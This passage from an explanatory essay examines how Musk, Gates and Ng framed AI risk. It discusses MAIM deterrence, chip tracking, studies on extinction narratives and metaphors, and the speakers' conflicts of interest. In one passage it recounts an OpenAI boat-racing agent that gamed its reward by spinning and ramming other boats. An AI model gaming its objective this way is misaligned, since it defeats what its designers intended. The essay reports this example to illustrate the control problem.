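*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most ambitious use of the comparison. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang works at Meta. They start from mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back. Their version is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tries to dominate the others by building a superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and later perhaps by bombing the data centres. Since each country knows this, the threat should deter them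 all from trying.

They also want governments to track AI chips as they do enriched uranium, mainly to keep the chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* explains both parts of the plan to a general audience.

MAIM has the advantage that rivals do not need to trust each other. Large data centres are also hard to hide and easy to damage. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires a government to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence and act before it gets there. Acting too early may start a war over an ordinary data centre, and sabotage may no longer work if the government waits too long. Musk's hard takeoff would make the right moment especially easy to miss.

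Hendrycks and colleagues also recall Compton's response to the fear that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. By a later account, he would accept a chance of no more than three in a million. Ng's estimate for the Senate is within that limit, while Musk's lowest figure, 10%, is more than 30,000 times that limit. But nobody can calculate whether AI meets the limit, as physicists could for the bomb.

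Narayanan and Kapoor reject the whole approach. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they argue that nuclear controls were enormously expensive, and worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. They say that AI has no equivalent and that rivals can match the best models within months, so governments would have to keep adding restrictions, first on models anyone can download and eventually on research. If one breakthrough made training cheap, the defence could fail at once.

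They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks from any source. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their software. Unlike chip controls, these measures are good ideas even if AI turns out to be harmless. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that the comparison gives people too much confidence that governments can stop models from spreading.

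This case is strong for the models of 2026 but weaker for a superintelligence. Better software makes a hospital safer from criminals, but probably not from a machine that far exceeds the best human hackers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that controlling who has AI might be necessary if it became superintelligent, but they don't expect that to happen, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. The disagreement about chips is therefore largely the same as the 2015 disagreement about whether superintelligence is worth planning for.

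### Looking for hidden chips

AI has a physical bottleneck, at least for now, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that there is none. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory those processors need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing an international agreement. They think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

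The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It had matched only 15% to specific buildings, though it had not looked for smaller sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Half a million H100s with no known owner would fill about fifty data centres of that size.

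Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other kinds of enforcement do. As the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, a violator can use a smaller building, and there are many more small buildings to search.

Inspectors could start visiting known data centres now with existing technology, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of people and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving inspectors, are not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to monitor the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world without either side having to trust the other's chips. To show why this matters, it quotes Vice President Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous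 AI development and said he didn't know, partly because he couldn't tell whether China would pause too.

All these methods check what the chips are doing. They could show whether a rival had stopped training a model, which is what Vance wanted to know, but none can show whether a model is safe. They would also work better the sooner governments agreed to use them. Once inspectors track every new chip, they only have to search for those sold earlier, and the number of those grows every month until tracking starts.

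## Do warnings from famous people help the public understand the risk?

Musk and Gates certainly got people's attention, but it is less clear that those people learned more about the danger. Millions have heard AI compared to a demon, a nuclear weapon or an overcrowded Mars, while few have read a proposal for inspecting data centres. Most of those who heard the comparisons probably did so in a short news item about what a billionaire thought.

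### From control to killer robots

When Gates wrote on Reddit in January 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence, Popular Science objected that neither he nor Musk was an AI researcher. Its writer had asked several AI researchers about superintelligence and concluded that they did not expect it to take them by surprise. The writer had also asked Vicarious, one of the AI companies Musk had invested in, what it was doing to guard against superintelligence. It was doing nothing, although Musk had written that the leading companies "have taken great steps to ensure safety".

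This was good reporting because it checked something Musk had said. But a company's lack of precautions is reassuring only to people who already know that it doesn't need any.

Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it, though researchers do know more than Musk about what their systems can do, and his forecasts have been poor. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, recalled that LeCun, one of the magazine's experts, thought a machine that could beat a professional at Go was unlikely to exist. DeepMind revealed one two weeks later. Another of the experts, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

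Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also changed his tone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an article in which he dismissed Musk's fears because Musk was "no computer scientist", and another, from 2023, in which Schmidt called AI an "existential risk". By then computer scientists were giving similar warnings, so the complaint about credentials was much weaker.

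Musk's quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, drew more attention to the two men than to AI. It began privately in November 2014, when Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in Palo Alto with LeCun and other colleagues, who failed to persuade him that he was wrong about AI. In a live video in July 2017, Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible", arguing that panic could deprive people of the benefits of self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

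Musk did not say what Zuckerberg had misunderstood, so a reader could learn nothing about AI from the reply. But it had about 36,000 likes by the time Metz wrote about the feud, while Musk's 2014 tweet recommending Bostrom's book had about 3,100. Musk had gained many followers in between, which must explain part of the difference.

Metz summed up Musk's fear as the idea that machines smarter than humans "could turn against us", and referred readers to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. But the machine in Bostrom's smile example never turns against anyone, because it only follows a badly chosen instruction. The headline of Metz's article mentioned "killer robots", but further down the article gives a much better illustration, a small, real case of the control problem. OpenAI had trained a system to win points in a boat-racing game, and it did so by spinning in circles and ramming other boats.

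Musk and Ng shared responsibility for this with journalists. Musk had joked about *The Terminator* and talked about summoning a demon, and Ng kept bringing up killer robots to dismiss them. Hassabis told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme, and that people should use the calm years to prepare. His point about preparing was closer to what Musk and Ng had actually disagreed about in 2015.

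In August 2019 Musk debated Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, at an AI conference in Shanghai. Ma expected AI to give people a twelve-hour working week. He thought people would stay smarter than computers and that machines could not control the people who invented them. Musk disagreed with nearly all of this. Ma's last argument is easy to test, because a good chess program beats the people who wrote it. But the two men moved on to Mars, education and the meaning of life, and much of the coverage treated the debate as a clash between an optimist and a pessimist.

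### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Ng complained that alarm about evil AI was drawing attention away from job losses. The editors of *Nature* made a broader objection in 2023, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. If they were right, reading about extinction would make people less worried about the risks AI already poses.

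Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect readers in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 3,000, half of them British, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

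As expected, the headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point while the rest stayed where they were.

The test of distraction is what the same headlines did to views about immediate harms.

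| Experiment | What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Whether AI could cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| Second | How likely they were | 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| Second | How much they would matter | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| Third | Whether AI could cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
| Third | How likely they were | 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
| Third | How much they would matter | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

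Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so a few would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the first change in the table, a rise in concern, was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold after the correction, and the larger third experiment found no similar drop.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had seen. But the experiments measured people's answers soon after they read a few headlines, and years of such headlines might have a different effect. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion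 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Another version of the complaint is that institutions have limited time. A person can worry about both extinction and biased lending software, but a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether concern about extinction displaces work on other harms in this way. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, and notes that an experiment on individuals can't determine the effects on funding or regulation.

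Narayanan once made the distraction argument himself but has dropped both versions. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that he was wrong, and that groups worried about present harms and groups worried about catastrophe had often helped each other in politics without wanting to work together. His example was President Biden's 2023 order on AI. He still disagrees with most people who fear superintelligence, so he had little reason to concede the point unless he believed it.

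A commenter on the same post pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi had not shown the reverse, that talk of present harms leaves concern about extinction intact. Someone who thinks the real problem is biased software may be satisfied once a company fixes the bias, and see no reason to slow AI development.

### Do metaphors change what people want done?

Ng's Mars analogy suggests waiting, while Musk's nuclear analogy suggests building the containment first. If a metaphor alone can change people's minds, both men had more influence than their arguments deserved.

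The best-known experiments on how metaphors affect opinion are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" it, but both groups saw the same statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" group suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. The rest mostly wanted social reforms. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as what had influenced them.

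Changing a single word in a new version of the crime report had a similar effect. But the effect disappeared when people merely thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading about crime. It also disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report, which suggests that people use a metaphor to interpret what they read next.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and found no such effect, even in the largest, which had 1,026 participants. They added a version without a metaphor, which simply called crime a "problem". In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, support for enforcement rose after reading any version, so reading about crime itself seemed to change people's views.

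Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) by reclassifying one of the five policies that participants had ranked. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch schemes as enforcement. That matched public opinion in 2011, but by 2014 people who rated the policies saw such schemes as closer to social reform. With the new classification, the effect reappeared in the other team's largest experiment. The correction is reasonable, but a finding is fragile if reclassifying one policy can turn a failed replication into a successful one.

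In another, cleaner test, 521 people chose between more street patrols and better schools. In the "beast" group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the "virus" group. That gap of less than eight percentage points was smaller than the 18-point gap in the first experiment, though the two experiments asked the question differently. Among Republicans, 70.7% chose patrols, compared with 48.8% of Democrats, a gap of 22 points. A metaphor may therefore influence people's choices, but much less than their politics do.

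Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a similar experiment about AI. Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading a set of articles on it. Some read about how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same article with "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Hou and colleagues did the same with articles about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy.

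They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two explanations:

$$BF=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{the text changed views})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{it did not})}.$$

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if the text had an effect as if it had none, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured humanlike wording making no difference on all but one measure, which was inconclusive.

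The remaining 97 of the 815 participants read articles about catastrophe, including a passage that compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. They became gloomier about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). The evidence favoured no change, by about seven to one, in their views on whether AI would replace human workers, which counts slightly against Ng's complaint that such talk hides job losses.

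The result most relevant to Musk's warnings, on worry about losing control of AI, was inconclusive. People thought worse of AI after reading the articles, but the experiment couldn't show that they had become more worried about losing control of it. There were only 97 readers, and the questions about control differed before and after, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if alarming articles are better at conveying that something is bad than at explaining what it is.

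Metaphors might matter more to lawmakers than to the public. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 ways of describing AI and what each draws policymakers' attention to. Four come up in this dispute. The Mars analogy is not on his list, probably because it describes when a danger will arrive rather than what AI is.

| Comparison | Who used it | What it brings to mind | What it leaves out |
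|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Ng | Usefulness everywhere, changes in industry | Electricity can't pursue a goal |
| Killer robot | Ng, to dismiss it | War, weapons law, human dignity | Harm from a machine nobody built as a weapon |
| Demon | Musk | A force beyond human understanding or control | Engineers build AI and can study it |
| Nuclear weapon | Musk | Races between countries, the spread of weapons | Anyone with a copy of a model can copy it again |
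| Overpopulation on Mars | Ng | A danger too remote to work on | A danger that comes with little warning |

Maas points out that courts often deal with a new technology by likening it to an old one. If an American judge thinks a chatbot resembles a search engine, the law may protect the company that runs it from lawsuits over its output, but if the judge thinks the chatbot is more like an author, the company may have to pay. A comparison can therefore have large effects even if it barely moves public opinion. Maas suggests asking which features a comparison highlights, which it hides, and what other comparisons were available, rather than looking for the one correct metaphor.

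### Concern without urgency

Most people already say they are worried about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites several polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, a figure that has held steady.

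People who express concern about AI in a poll may not be very concerned. A survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 found that the public ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters and statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

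Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for campaign groups and a campaign agency, were looking for messages that would get people to act. People can still learn something true from a message that doesn't move them to act, but the result matters for Musk because he also wanted governments to act. Gates's essay of August 2026 was closer to what the researchers recommend, since it gave jobs and children far more space than loss of control.

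They offer three reasons why extinction is a hard subject: people avoid thinking about death, pay more attention to things that resemble their own experience, and underestimate exponential growth. The last makes a fast takeoff especially hard to explain. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR reported, it grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. Someone who pictures steady growth will expect far less and may think the person giving the warning is exaggerating.

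Nuclear war is a counterexample, since it also threatens everyone and people did campaign against it. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions had lived through the bombing of other cities. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could draw on those memories. If they are right, Musk's nuclear comparison gave his audience something to picture, which a superintelligence by itself does not. But the picture was of an explosion, which is not much like a machine that people can't correct.

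### Does the messenger matter?

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment in which students read articles on several topics, including whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students thought the submarine article came from Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all topics combined, more students changed their minds when they trusted the source. Four weeks later, this difference had disappeared. The students remembered much of what they had read but seem to have stopped connecting it with its source.

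A trusted name may therefore help an argument at first and matter less over time. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of their headlines, and Hou and colleagues varied the language of their articles. Neither team compared the same warning from different people, so we can't tell from their results how much Musk's or Gates's name added to a warning's effect.

Surveys suggest that the public trusts some messengers more than others. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018, half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and 44% had that much confidence in technology companies. Respondents had the least confidence in Facebook of all the organisations listed. People who distrusted Facebook had little reason to feel reassured when Zuckerberg told them not to worry. But trusting someone to build AI is different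 from trusting their warning about it, so a person might distrust Musk's company and still take his fear seriously.

A warning from a famous but politically divisive person could reach the whole public and persuade only half of it. Musk worked for President Trump in 2025, and many Americans now judge what he says by their opinion of that work. The 22-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in the crime experiment suggests how strongly party loyalty can shape views on policy.

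Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s which found that voters made decisions mainly by talking to influential people in their own communities. Celebrities may matter most by giving those people something to discuss. Musk and Gates did this with Bostrom's book, which gave its readers a much fuller argument than either man gave on stage.

### What each man stands to gain

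Musk, Gates and Ng all have money or loyalties at stake. Musk's companies sell AI and self-driving cars. A few weeks after he told Facebook's researchers over dinner that AI was dangerous, he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of people who could work on Tesla's self-driving project. His fear may have been sincere, but a slower AI race would also have helped him in 2023, when he was starting a company well behind its rivals. His more optimistic forecasts also serve his interests, since Tesla hopes to sell the robots that are supposed to bring abundance.

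Gates discloses his ties to Microsoft, which sells AI and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Strict regulation could cost Microsoft money. But he proposes banning the release of powerful models whose safeguards users can remove, which would mainly affect companies that give their models away, some of which compete with Microsoft and OpenAI.

Ng made the Mars analogy while working for Baidu, which was spending heavily on AI. He now runs a fund that starts and invests in AI companies, and he joined Amazon's board in 2024. Small companies benefit from free models and would find new rules expensive. Ng has accused large companies of spreading fear because it helps their business, but his own business interests also benefit when he reassures people about AI.

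These interests don't prove anyone's view wrong. In 2015, Musk thought that work on superintelligence should already be under way, and Ng thought that it shouldn't. Both worked in the industry and one of them had to be right, so a rule that rejected every claim from someone with an interest would reject the correct view along with the mistaken one.

An interest does affect how much someone's word is worth. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. An independent expert would give a warning 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Bayes' rule, which sets out how evidence should change a probability, gives the listener's new estimate after hearing the warning:

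$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}\approx 31\%.$$

Now suppose the speaker profits from alarm and would give the warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real. The warning then gives the listener no reason to raise or lower the 10% estimate. The same calculation applies to reassurance from someone who profits from calm.

Who the speaker is matters only when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Anyone can examine the argument Gates made at Boao, regardless of who owns shares in Microsoft. Ng showed the working behind his estimate for the Senate, so a reader can replace any guess that looks too low. Musk showed no working for his estimate of 10 to 20%, so listeners have little except their opinion of him to judge it by.
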